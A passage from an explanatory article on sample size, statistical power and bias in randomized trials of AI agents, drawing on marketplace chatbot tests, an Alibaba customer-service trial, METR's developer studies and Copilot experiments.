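### What "no detectable impact" rules out

Fang and colleagues report effects ranging from "no detectable impact" to 16.3% across the seven applications. The two without a detectable impact are the phone messages and the Google ad titles, but their intervals have quite different implications for a company deciding whether to use them.

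The Google test rules out a gain of more than about 3%, well short of the 10% a company might have hoped for. It does not rule out a 12% loss, and that possibility is worth taking seriously because ads with AI-written titles also got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which nobody had adapted to advertising, dropped words such as "New Arrival" that attract shoppers.

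In the test of phone messages, the interval from −5% to +8% is for the average effect on everyone in the treatment group, but the marketplace sent AI-written messages to only about 40% of them, as a precaution. If those 40% were a random selection, the effect on people who received the messages is 2.5 times the average, and its interval runs from −12% to +20%. Even with 13.7 million people in the experiment, the marketplace could not tell whether the messages cut sales to recipients by a tenth or raised them by a fifth.

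A significant gain in sales does not show that an application adds value unless its cost is also known, and Fang and colleagues did not observe what the AI cost. The chatbot raised sales by 27 cents per shopper who asked a question, with an interval from 8 to 46 cents. Assuming a gross margin of 25%, that interval is equivalent to between 2 and 12 cents of profit before the cost of the AI. If a conversation costs 1 cent, the chatbot almost certainly makes a profit, and if it costs 20 cents, it almost certainly makes a loss. At 6 cents, the results are consistent with either.

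### Counting purchases instead of dollars

Whether someone buys is less noisy than how much they spend. Fang and colleagues found that the phone messages raised the share of people who bought something by 3.0%, which was statistically significant, while the effect on sales was not. The minimum detectable effect was about 4% for purchases and 9% for sales. Detecting a 4% effect on sales would take a sample five or six times larger.

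A gain in purchases may not bring an equal gain in revenue, because the messages could have drawn in people who spend less. The estimated change in spending per buyer was −1.3%, with an interval from about −7% to +4%, so the experiment does not rule out a drop large enough to cancel the extra purchases.

*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) studied 432 experiments with display ads on Google's advertising network. The ads had larger effects on site visits than on purchases and sign-ups, so the effects on visits were easier to detect. But the visitors the ads brought in were less likely to buy than ordinary visitors. In the median campaign, a 10% increase in visits came with only a 5.1% increase in purchases, sign-ups and similar actions. A company that measures its agent's effect on clicks or conversations and assumes that sales will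 rise in proportion would probably overestimate the gain.

### When the effect is large

The argument from advertising shows that a small effect can be enough to pay for a cheap treatment, but not that the effect must be small. Lewis and Rao expect small effects from ads in a mature market where large companies already advertise a great deal. AI agents are new, and some replace nothing, so their effects may be larger.

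For example, the chatbot's 16.3% gain was measured against a control group that received no help. When the marketplace improved something that already worked, such as search, the gains were 2% to 3%. A company can use this difference to roughly estimate how large a test it needs. An agent that answers customers nobody was answering may have an effect of 10% or more, while an agent that replaces a competent team or a well-tuned system probably will not.

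Other recent tests have also found large effects. *SPAR* (2026) tested a sales agent that contacts merchants on 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform. Each group had more than 30,000 merchants, and the share who made the target purchase within seven days was 15.8% higher with the agent than with a simpler version of it. Since the control group also had an agent, the test measured an improvement to the agent rather than the value of having one.

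*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to no agent, a general-purpose model or Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got human staff instead. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%, with an interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. That interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 7%, which is large even with millions of visitors in each group. If Javo's true effect had been 3%, the trial would probably not have detected it.

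Platforms with heavy traffic can detect smaller effects. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) compared two language models on 10% of a platform's traffic for two weeks, and one raised a measure of merchandise sales by 5.07%, with an interval from 3.2% to 6.9%. That interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 2.7%.

A large estimate may also be partly luck. The 16.3% gain in sales that Fang and colleagues reported for the chatbot is almost the same size as the test's minimum detectable effect. If the true effect were 8%, the test would find a significant gain only 28% of the time, and those significant gains would average 15%, close to the reported figure. The share of shoppers who bought something is better evidence that the chatbot worked. It rose by 21.7%, more than five standard errors, so the chatbot almost certainly increased purchases. But a company planning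 its budget should assume a sales gain below 16.3%.

### Savings in labor

Many companies buy an agent to do work that they now pay people to do, and the money this saves is much easier to measure than a change in sales. A company knows what it pays its staff and what it pays for the agent, and it can estimate the average minutes per conversation from a few hundred conversations. It is harder to tell whether the agent sells less than the people it replaces.

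Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot with the marketplace's human staff in a separate experiment with 44,736 shoppers. Shoppers who got the chatbot spent 3.7% more, with an interval from about −6% to +14%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched human service, but the data are also consistent with a loss of about 6% of sales.

Whether a possible loss of that size matters depends on how it compares with the saving. In Tannenbaum's trial, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo converted, meaning that they bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. The trial showed that Javo's rate was no more than 7% below the staff's, a margin Tannenbaum had fixed in advance. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation as the staff did.

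Suppose a conversation costs $5 with a person and 9 cents with the agent, a saving of $4.91. If 11.2% of conversations end in an $80 order with a 50% margin, the average conversation brings in $4.48 of gross profit. A 7% loss of sales, the worst case consistent with the trial, would cost 31 cents per conversation, so the agent would still add value. A shop that sells $1,500 sofas at the same conversion rate and margin earns $84 per conversation, and a 7% loss would cost it $5.88, more than the agent saves. The sofa shop therefore needs a much larger test to tell whether the agent adds value.

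The saving is also real only if the company spends less on staff or gives them other useful work. Otherwise, the company pays for the agent on top of the same payroll.

### Pooling many small tests

When one test is too small, a company can combine several. Johnson and colleagues studied display ad experiments that averaged 4 million users and 20 days. Of the 184 that recorded purchases, sign-ups or similar actions, only 53 found a significant increase, so most advertisers learned little from their own test. But if the ads had done nothing, chance alone would have produced about 5 significant increases, and the probability of getting 53 would be below 10⁻³⁹. Together, the experiments are very strong evidence that display ads work on average, with a median increase of 8.1%.

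Averaging many tests would reduce the standard error in the same way for AI agents. Suppose 100 retailers each test the accessories agent on 20,000 visitors per group, and each estimate has a standard error of 10% of average sales. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the standard error of the average estimate is 10%/√100, or 1%, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8%. Few retailers could arrange this themselves, but the vendor of an agent could, as Tannenbaum did with 100 sites. Because the vendor has an interest in the result, buyers would want the outcome measures and the analysis chosen before the tests start.

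Pooling results from several applications only works if the failures are included. Fang and colleagues estimate that the gains from four applications add up to $4.63 to $5.18 per consumer per year. They leave out the Google ad titles, the one application with a negative estimate, arguing that the marketplace could easily improve it. The range reflects different assumptions about the chatbot and the phone messages, and does not account for chance. The standard errors of the four estimates, scaled up to a year, add about $3 of uncertainty in each direction.

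A pooled average is also a poor guide to the effect at any one company. In the experiments that Johnson and colleagues studied, the estimated effects on purchases and similar actions ranged from a 9% fall near the bottom to an 83% rise near the top. That spread comes partly from chance and partly from real differences in effect. Lewis and Rao suggest that a firm could learn the average effect of its advertising by running repeated $500,000 experiments, but they doubt that this would help it judge a single campaign, because each new result provides so little information.

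A retailer can calculate how little weight to give its own test. Suppose the pooled tests show that the accessories agent raises sales by 3% on average, and that the true effect varies between shops with a standard deviation of 3 points. The retailer's own test, with a standard error of 10 points, shows a gain of 20%. The best estimate for the shop gives its own test a weight of 3²/(3² + 10²), or 8%, and the pooled average the other 92%, which comes to a gain of 4.4%.

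## Tasks, workers and firms as units of evidence

The sample sizes above are minimums partly because claims from the same worker resemble each other. A company that counts tasks when it should count workers can overestimate its sample size more than tenfold.

The unit of randomization is the task, customer, worker, team or firm that the company randomly assigns to have the agent or not. The bicycle retailer assigned its support agent claim by claim. It could instead have given the agent to half of its workers for all their claims.

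### The design effect

Suppose the retailer's 400 claims came from 20 workers with 20 claims each. The standard deviation across claims is 30 minutes, which is a variance of 900. The workers differ in speed, and their averages over many claims have a standard deviation of 9.5 minutes, a variance of about 90. Lasting differences between workers account for a tenth of the variation. This share is the within-cluster correlation, ρ, which also equals the correlation between the times of two claims that the same worker handles. The retailer can calculate it from past records.

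Averaging more claims from one worker evens out the differences between claims but not the worker's own speed. With *m* claims, the variance of a worker's average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m* = (σ²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If the claims were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/*m*. The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

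If the retailer assigns whole workers, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so its 400 claims give about as much information as 138 independent ones. The standard error of the time saved rises from 3 minutes to 5.1. The minimum detectable effect rises from 8.4 minutes to about 15, partly because the usual multiplier of 2.8 standard errors assumes many units, and a test with few units needs a larger one. The multiplier is about 3.0 with ten workers in each group, 3.2 with five, 3.7 with three and 5.4 with two.

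More claims from the same 20 workers would help only a little, because even with unlimited claims the minimum detectable effect would stay near 13 minutes. Getting back to 8.4 minutes would take about 58 workers with 20 claims each.

Many companies test an agent by giving it to one team and comparing that team with another. This pilot has one unit in each group, however many tasks the teams complete. If two of the retailer's workers both worked by hand, the difference between their long-run averages would have a standard deviation of 13 minutes. Comparing one worker who uses the agent with one who doesn't cannot separate that difference from the agent's effect.

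Assigning by claim avoids most of this, because a slow worker then slows both groups alike and the worker's speed drops out of the difference. The standard error is 2.85 minutes, slightly smaller than for 400 independent claims.

### 647 workers and 680,676 chats

Alibaba could not have relied on chats alone as evidence when it tested a customer-service agent on Taobao, its main marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the trial. From August 15 to 31, 2024, the company randomly gave the agent to 302 of 647 remote workers, while the other 345 worked without it. The agent took only standardized requests, which made up 5.8% of chats, and the worker supervised and could take over. Workers with the agent handled all other chats themselves, as before.

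The data cover 680,676 chats from all of August, or about 1,052 per worker. Even a within-worker correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 1 + 1,051 × 0.01, or about 11.5, so the chats would provide about as much information as 59,000 independent ones. The table shows how much this effective sample size depends on the assumed correlation.

| Within-worker correlation | Design effect | Effective number of chats |
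|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.1 | 332,000 |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 59,000 |
| 0.05 | 54 | 12,700 |
| 0.10 | 106 | 6,400 |

At a correlation of 0.01, doubling the number of workers would add 59,000 effective chats, while doubling the number of chats per worker would add fewer than 3,000.

Wang and colleagues lost less precision than that because they compared each worker with the same worker's record from the first half of August, which removes lasting differences between workers in speed or charm. Their standard error for the average customer rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, is 0.033. It would have been about 0.021 if the 115,243 rated chats had been independent and evenly spread over the month. The variance is therefore about 2.5 times what it would have been in that case, and some of the increase comes from averaging the data by worker and day.

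### Better ratings on chats the agent never touched

The table gives the effects with 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors. Wang and colleagues read their coefficients for the logarithm of chat duration directly as percentages, which overstates large reductions, so the duration effects in the table have been converted to exact percentage changes.

| Chats | Duration | Customers who came back with the same issue within 7 days | Rating |
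|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.1% | +0.3 points (−0.5 to +1.1) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |
| Eligible for the agent (5.8%) | −15.5% | +2.3 points (−0.6 to +5.2) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| Not eligible (94.2%) | −1.8% | +0.2 points (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |

Customers rated the eligible chats much lower when the agent handled them, but rated the other chats higher when the worker had an agent. The higher ratings are a spillover, an effect of the agent on work it did not do. Wang and colleagues attribute this spillover to attention. Workers handle about three chats at once, and those with the agent switched away from each of their own chats less often and spent 6 seconds less away from it. That reduction is small compared with the average of 213 seconds away, so the explanation is less certain than the rating gain.

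Whether the agent appears to raise or lower ratings depends on whether the spillover is counted. Ratings fell by 0.41 in the 5.8% of chats the agent touched and rose by 0.09 in the other 94.2%. The weighted average, 0.058 × (−0.41) + 0.942 × 0.09, is about +0.06, which matches the measured effect on all chats. All of that gain and roughly two-thirds of the time saved come from chats the agent never touched.

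If Alibaba had assigned the agent chat by chat among the eligible ones, every worker would have had the agent for some chats and so more attention for the rest, including the eligible chats in the control group. If those control chats had also gained 0.09, the test would have shown the agent lowering ratings by 0.50 instead of 0.41. It would also have missed the gain on the other 94% of chats, because there would have been no workers without the agent for comparison. Alibaba might then have rejected an agent that made the average chat shorter without clearly changing the average rating.

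Assignment by chat could also have put the same customer in both groups. After 43% of chats, the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within a week. If the first chat went to the agent and the next to a person, the second rating would partly reflect the first conversation.

Spillovers can also make an agent look better than it is. If the retailer's workers put off claims without the agent until they are tired, those claims take longer than they would in a department with no agent, and the test overstates the time saved. And if the drafts remind workers of a warranty rule that they then apply by hand, errors fall in both groups and the test understates the benefit. Adding more claims to the test does not correct either bias. The remedy is to assign the agent by a unit large enough to contain the spillover, such as the worker or the whole department, and to accept the resulting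 design effect.

Even with 647 workers, the study by Wang and colleagues did not settle whether the agent increased repeat contacts. They conclude that its effects were limited, but for eligible chats the interval extends to an increase of 5.2 points, on a base of roughly 43%. The increase became statistically significant when they reanalyzed the data by hour instead of by day.

The researchers also grouped agent chats by how the agent's attempt ended and compared each group with similar chats in the control group. The agent finished alone in 35% of cases, and those chats were 48% shorter and rated 0.86 lower. In 44%, an algorithm called in the worker because the issue was beyond the agent, and ratings matched those of human-only chats. In 9%, the algorithm called in the worker because the customer was already frustrated, and those chats took 50% longer and were rated 0.93 lower. These endings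 were not randomly assigned, so a difficult customer may have caused both the frustration and the low rating.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR assigned AI by task, so it needed very few people. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers at $150 an hour. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task.

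When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on fixes after another developer reviewed the code. In the screen recordings that the researchers labeled, developers used AI on 84% of the tasks where it was allowed and on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was not.

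The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The estimate comes from the regression

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + ε,

where AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed it and 0 if not, and ε is the variation left unexplained. The forecast absorbs much of the difference between hard and easy tasks, which makes β more precise. The estimate of β, as above, is 0.172 with a standard error of 0.080.

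Lijo calculated that the minimum detectable effect for a trial of this size is 2.8 × 0.080 = 0.224, or an increase in time of about 25%, which is larger than the measured slowdown of 19%. Detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks, or nearly 90 developers at METR's 15 tasks per developer. If the true slowdown had been 10%, a trial like METR's would have produced a significant result about 22% of the time, and any such result would have estimated the slowdown at 17% or more.

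The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecasts than for a slowdown. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, which is −0.274 on the log scale and more than five standard errors below the estimate. The data therefore rule out a speedup that large, but it is still uncertain whether AI slowed the developers by a lot, a little or barely at all.

### Sixteen developers

Assignment by task cancels the differences in speed between developers, but AI may also help some developers more than others. If the true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of τ, the squared standard error in a study of *k* developers contains a term τ²/*k* that adding tasks does not reduce. Suppose τ is 0.3 on the log scale, the value Lijo uses in a simulation. With 16 developers, that term alone gives a standard error of 0.3/4 = 0.075, almost as large as METR's. Detecting a 10%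 effect would then take at least 78 developers, even with unlimited tasks from each.

Whether the calculation should include the variation between developers depends on the question. Becker and colleagues note that statistical theory does not necessarily call for clustering by developer in their study, because they did not sample developers at random and assigned AI by task. That is right if the question is how AI affected these 16 people. A company has to include the variation if it wants to know how AI would affect others like them, or if it tries an agent on 16 volunteers before buying it for 2,000 employees.

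With so few workers, the method of calculating the interval also matters. Lijo simulated trials with 16 workers and 15 tasks each. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 88% of trials when the method treated tasks as independent, and in 91% when it resampled whole workers. A jackknife reached 95%. It recalculates the estimate with each worker left out in turn, uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty, and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, here 2.13. This method produced the wider interval for METR's slowdown, from −0.2% to +41.6%.

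Splitting 16 developers into subgroups leaves very little data in each. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. After publication, a second developer reported that they had misstated their experience and had more than 100 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks moved the estimate for the experienced group to about zero.

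### Why the same data give 19% and 24%

The 19% describes the typical task, because the regression uses the logarithm of time, and the 24% describes total hours. Both figures adjust for forecasts. More big tasks on which AI did worse could have produced the gap, but Lijo finds little sign of that.

The explanation is mostly spread. After adjustment, times with AI had a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale, against 0.60 without it. If times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, the average time is the typical time multiplied by e^(*s*²/2), where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The wider spread therefore raises the ratio of averages by a further factor of

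e^((0.66² − 0.60²)/2) ≈ 1.04,

and 1.19 × 1.04 is about 1.23. A few very slow tasks with AI add hours without changing the typical task much. Before any adjustment, the raw averages differ by 34%, because the tasks that the coin flip assigned to AI happened to be harder, with forecasts 9% longer on average.

The 19% and 24% figures don't describe current agents, because the developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues expected that better models could speed up the same people. METR's follow-up with tools from late 2025 suggested that returning developers worked faster with AI, but it had selection problems that more tasks would not have solved.

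### Copilot experiments with thousands of developers

Three companies tested an earlier coding tool on far more people. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot. The 2022–2023 version completed code as a developer typed, so it was not an agent.

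Here the unit was the developer or the team. The experiment at Microsoft randomly assigned 616 developers individually and another 1,130 in teams averaging 6.2 people, for a total of about 800 units. The outcome was the number of pull requests (finished pieces of code submitted for review) completed per week. The table gives the effect on developers who used the tool.

| Experiment | Assigned by | Developers | Effect on pull requests (standard error) | 95% interval | Weight in the pooled estimate |
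|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Developer or team | 1,746 | +27% (13) | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | Developer | 320 | +18% (19) | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | Team | 3,054 | +54% (43) | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| All three | | 4,867 after exclusions | +26% (10) | +6% to +46% | |

The pooled estimate weights each experiment by one over its squared standard error. The manufacturer's experiment had the most developers but the least weight. It gave every team access within two months, so teams differed in access for six weeks at most.

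The standard errors are large partly because output is uneven. Microsoft developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a developer completed none. Low take-up increased the standard errors more. Two weeks after the start, only 8.5% of the developers with access had signed up. Take-up reached 42.5% after two reminder emails in February 2023, and in April the company opened Copilot to everyone because the control group was asking for it.

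Partial use dilutes the average effect, as with the retailer's 160 claims out of 200. If only a share *s* of the people offered a tool use it, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/*s*². Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, which Cui and colleagues convert into a 22% increase per user. The ratio of these figures implies that use was, on average, about 18 percentage points higher in the group offered the tool. At that gap, a trial needs about 30 times as many developers as one in which everyone with access uses the tool and nobody else does.

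METR's study of 16 developers gave roughly as precise an estimate as the Copilot trials did with 4,867. The standard error is about 9.5 percentage points for METR's 19% slowdown and 10.3 for the pooled Copilot gain. METR achieved this precision by comparing each developer with themselves, adjusting for forecasts and making sure that people followed their assignment. However, its result covers only 16 people working on tasks they had chosen.

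Only assigning Copilot by developer or team could have captured its effect on the rest of a developer's job. But a tool can more easily inflate a measure based on the number of pull requests than one based on the time taken to finish a task defined in advance. Becker and colleagues note that AI can lead developers to write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces without getting more done. At Accenture, the share of code builds that succeeded fell by 17% among Copilot users, with a standard error of 7.

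The pooled gain of 26% is below the minimum detectable effect of about 29%. If the true gain were 10%, three experiments like these would together produce a significant result about 16% of the time, and the estimated gain in those cases would be at least 20%.

Accenture had also run another trial, which it abandoned after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. It estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues leave it out of their preferred figure because the company had no data on who used Copilot. Including it under conservative assumptions lowers the pooled gain only a little, to 21%. Trials can also lose units while they are running, and companies rarely publish the trials they abandon.

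### Tests on whole teams

Some outcomes exist only at the team level. Developers can write code faster while the team releases it no sooner, because the extra code waits for a reviewer. A test that assigns AI by developer mostly misses this delay, because developers with and without AI wait for the same reviewers.

No published trial has randomized enough software teams to show how AI affects their performance, so Alenezi (2026) simulated teams in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*. Each simulated team has eight developers who write, review, test and release code, and the teams adopt AI at different times over a year. Alenezi checked how often a statistical comparison of adopters with non-adopters detected the effects built into the model.

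| What the test has to detect | Teams | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A change in how often teams release software (about 21%) | 12 | 98% or more |
| A rise of about 4 points in the share of releases that fail | 48 | 89% |
| Whether that rise is larger in teams with weaker engineering | 192 | 61% |
| The same | 384 | 91% |

The increase from 48 teams to 384 follows from the formula. Comparing the effect in two halves of a sample doubles the standard error, because each half has half the teams and the comparison adds the noise of both. This quadruples the number of teams required. The difference between the halves is also smaller than the main effect, 2.8 points against 4.1, which multiplies the number by (4.1/2.8)², or about 2.1. Together the two factors require nearly nine times as many teams, close to the eight in the simulation. A company that wants to know which of its teams benefit most from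 an agent should expect to need a sample several times larger than one that shows a benefit on average.

These numbers are optimistic because the simulation assumes that the company knows exactly when each team adopted AI, records every failure correctly and keeps 30% of teams without AI all year. Alenezi also assumed the effects, based on earlier studies, rather than measuring them.

Release frequency is the easiest outcome to detect in this model, but it is a poor guide to value. Twelve teams are enough to detect an increase. In simulated teams with weak testing and little review capacity, the whole increase from AI-written code consists of unplanned releases that repair earlier ones. A company with 12 teams could get a highly significant result and mistake the extra repairs for productivity.

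### Tests on whole firms

An agent's effect on a firm's revenue may depend on the firm changing how it works, which randomizing tasks or workers within the firm cannot capture. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning instead randomized 515 young startups in a three-month accelerator program. They gave 255 of the firms examples of how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, and the other 260 formed the control group.

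The startups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times the revenue. The trial measured the value of knowing where to apply AI and did not compare firms with AI to firms without it.

Firms' revenues vary so much that even a near doubling could be due to chance. With 255 and 260 firms, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(1/255 + 1/260), or about 0.25, times the coefficient of variation. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the trial, only about a third of the startups had revenue at the start. If a third of firms have revenue, and revenue among them has a coefficient of variation of 2, the coefficient for all firms is √(3 × (1 + 2²) − 1), or about 3.7. The minimum detectable effect is then about 92%, almost exactly the reported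 gain.

That calculation leaves out what each firm earned before the program, and adjusting for it could make the comparison more precise. If the calculation is roughly right, a true gain of 40% would have been significant only about 23% of the time, and any significant estimate would have been 65% or more. The gain in completed tasks is easier to believe if tasks vary less than revenue does. A 12% effect is detectable with this many firms if the coefficient of variation is 0.5 or less.

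A trial in Kenya had more firms and found no statistically significant average effect on revenue or profit. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs to receive either a standard business guide or advice over WhatsApp from an AI mentor built on GPT-4. The study later appeared in a journal as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

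If profit had a coefficient of variation of 1 and the groups were equal in size, the minimum detectable effect was 22%. A true gain of 10% would have gone undetected about three times out of four. Cui and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that the best-performing entrepreneurs gained more than the rest, but comparing subgroups takes several times as many firms as estimating the average effect.

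Whole firms can also affect one another. If an agent helps one bicycle shop win customers from another in the same town, and the second shop is in the control group, the measured gain counts each of those customers twice, once as a sale gained and once as a sale lost. Assigning entire towns to treatment or control would fix this but leave even fewer units.

Few companies can run such a trial, since a company that tests an agent on itself is a single firm. An accelerator or a vendor can assign many firms, but can still detect only large effects. With the coefficient of variation of 3.7 assumed for the startups, detecting a 10% gain in revenue would take about 22,000 firms in each group.

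## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

Adding tasks, workers or firms makes an estimate more precise, but it does not correct a mistake in how a company selected or compared them. An estimate's error consists of chance error, which varies each time someone repeats the test and shrinks as the sample grows, and bias, which stays the same in every repetition and would remain even with unlimited data.

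Suppose the bicycle retailer lets its workers choose which warranty claims to enter in a test, then uses a random number to decide whether they may use the support agent on each one. The agent saves 36 minutes on the quarter of claims with the messiest paperwork and 12 minutes on the others, an average of 18 minutes. Workers dread doing the messy claims by hand, so they keep them out of the test. The remaining claims are assigned correctly at random, but on average the test shows a saving of 12 minutes.

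| Claims in the test | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 minutes | 0.2 to 23.8 | 83% |
| 400 | 3 minutes | 6.1 to 17.9 | 48% |
| 4,000 | 0.95 minutes | 10.1 to 13.9 | almost none |
| 40,000 | 0.3 minutes | 11.4 to 12.6 | almost none |

The typical error of an estimate is √(bias² + standard error²). For the test with 40,000 claims, that is √(6² + 0.3²), or about 6 minutes, the same as for an unbiased test of 100 claims. The large test would also lead the retailer to the wrong decision. The 12 minutes it measures are worth $6, while the agent's fee and extra errors cost $7.50, so the agent would appear to lose $1.50 per claim when it actually adds $1.50.

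### METR's late-2025 trial

METR had a similar problem when it repeated its early-2025 trial of AI coding tools. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, some of them small and new. As before, the developers listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The data cover more than 800 tasks by the 57 developers in 143 repositories.

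Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The widths of these intervals imply that the trial could reliably detect a cut in time of about 16% among new developers and about a third among returning ones.

METR believes that AI probably sped these developers up by more than the data show, and calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much. It doubts the data because of who took part, which tasks they offered and how they recorded their time. Collecting more tasks in the same way would not remove these problems.

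### Missing developers and missing tasks

A growing share of developers declined to join the trial because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, even though it paid $50 an hour for tasks they chose. The trial therefore lacks the people who expect the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If the missing people and tasks are the ones that gain most from AI, both kinds of selection make the trial underestimate the time AI saves.

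METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse, since higher pay makes up for more tedium. The cut makes the results harder to compare with the first trial's. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster among returning developers reflects both better tools and changes in who came back and what they submitted.

All of this assumes that developers can tell where AI helps them, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about the average. They may still be able to rank tasks by how much AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the public data and found that AI cut time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of an hour or more, and by 5% on the others. This is weak evidence that they can rank tasks, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly to get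 a larger gap and did not calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

The error in the measured 6% saving depends on how much work is missing from the sample and how much AI helps with that work. If half the work is missing and AI halves the time it takes, the saving across all the work is (6% + 50%)/2, or 28%. If AI does nothing for the missing half, the saving is 3%. TFD assumes that the missing half resembles the tasks and developers with the largest measured gains, and estimates a saving of about 20%. METR thinks that selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, so half is probably too much. Doubling the number of tasks would narrow the interval around 6% by about 30%, but it would not narrow the range from 3% to 28%.

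### Unfinished tasks, unlogged time and leaky control groups

Some developers in METR's trial were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours by hand and half take 10, and AI halves both. The averages are 6 hours without AI and 3 with it. If developers abandon half of the 10-hour tasks in the control group, the average for its finished tasks falls to 4.7 hours, and the apparent saving falls from 50% to 36%. Adjusting for forecasts of task length corrects this if the forecasts identify the long tasks, but not if developers give up on tasks that they discover are long only after starting.

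When one group loses more people than the other, researchers can calculate how far the losses could have biased the result. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested ways of working with AI at a training event, where 55% of the treatment group produced no document on one task, compared with 37% of the control group. The researchers used Lee bounds, a method that estimates the effect twice. Each estimate removes results from the group with fewer losses until both groups have the same completion rate, but one removes the best results and the other removes the worst. Here that means removing 29% of the control group's results. If results follow a bell curve, the two estimates are almost one standard deviation apart, however many people take part.

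Agents also make time hard to record, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. A developer who supervises two agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task records twice the time actually spent, so the trial understates the saving. Logging only the minutes spent typing instructions leaves out the time lost to interruptions and overstates the saving. The design of METR's trial probably understates the saving too, because it compared tasks one at a time. Among seven technical staff whose work METR (2026) analyzed, the person with the largest estimated saving ran more than two agents at once on average in January 2026, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5.

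Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. The time saved would understate AI's benefit if they used it to write extra tests or documentation, and overstate it if their code was worse with AI.

People in the control group sometimes use AI anyway, which pulls the measured effect towards zero. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 84% of the treatment group used the AI assistant, and the researchers estimate that 13% of the control group also used AI. With this difference of 71 percentage points, a trial needs about twice as many people as it would with perfect compliance. Dividing the measured effect by 0.71 estimates what AI does for those who use it, but only if the 13% is right. The researchers inferred that figure from traces such as emojis and sudden jumps in word count, but 31% of the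 control group left the page during the task. If all of them had used AI, dividing by 0.71 would understate the effect by a quarter.

People can change how hard they work when they know which group they are in. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, control workers may become discouraged, which exaggerates the benefit of AI, or try to prove that they can match AI, which hides the benefit.

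### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Comparing customers who use an agent with customers who do not introduces selection bias, which random assignment avoids. That bias does not get smaller when the agent's effect is small, so the comparison is least reliable for the effects that are also hardest to detect.

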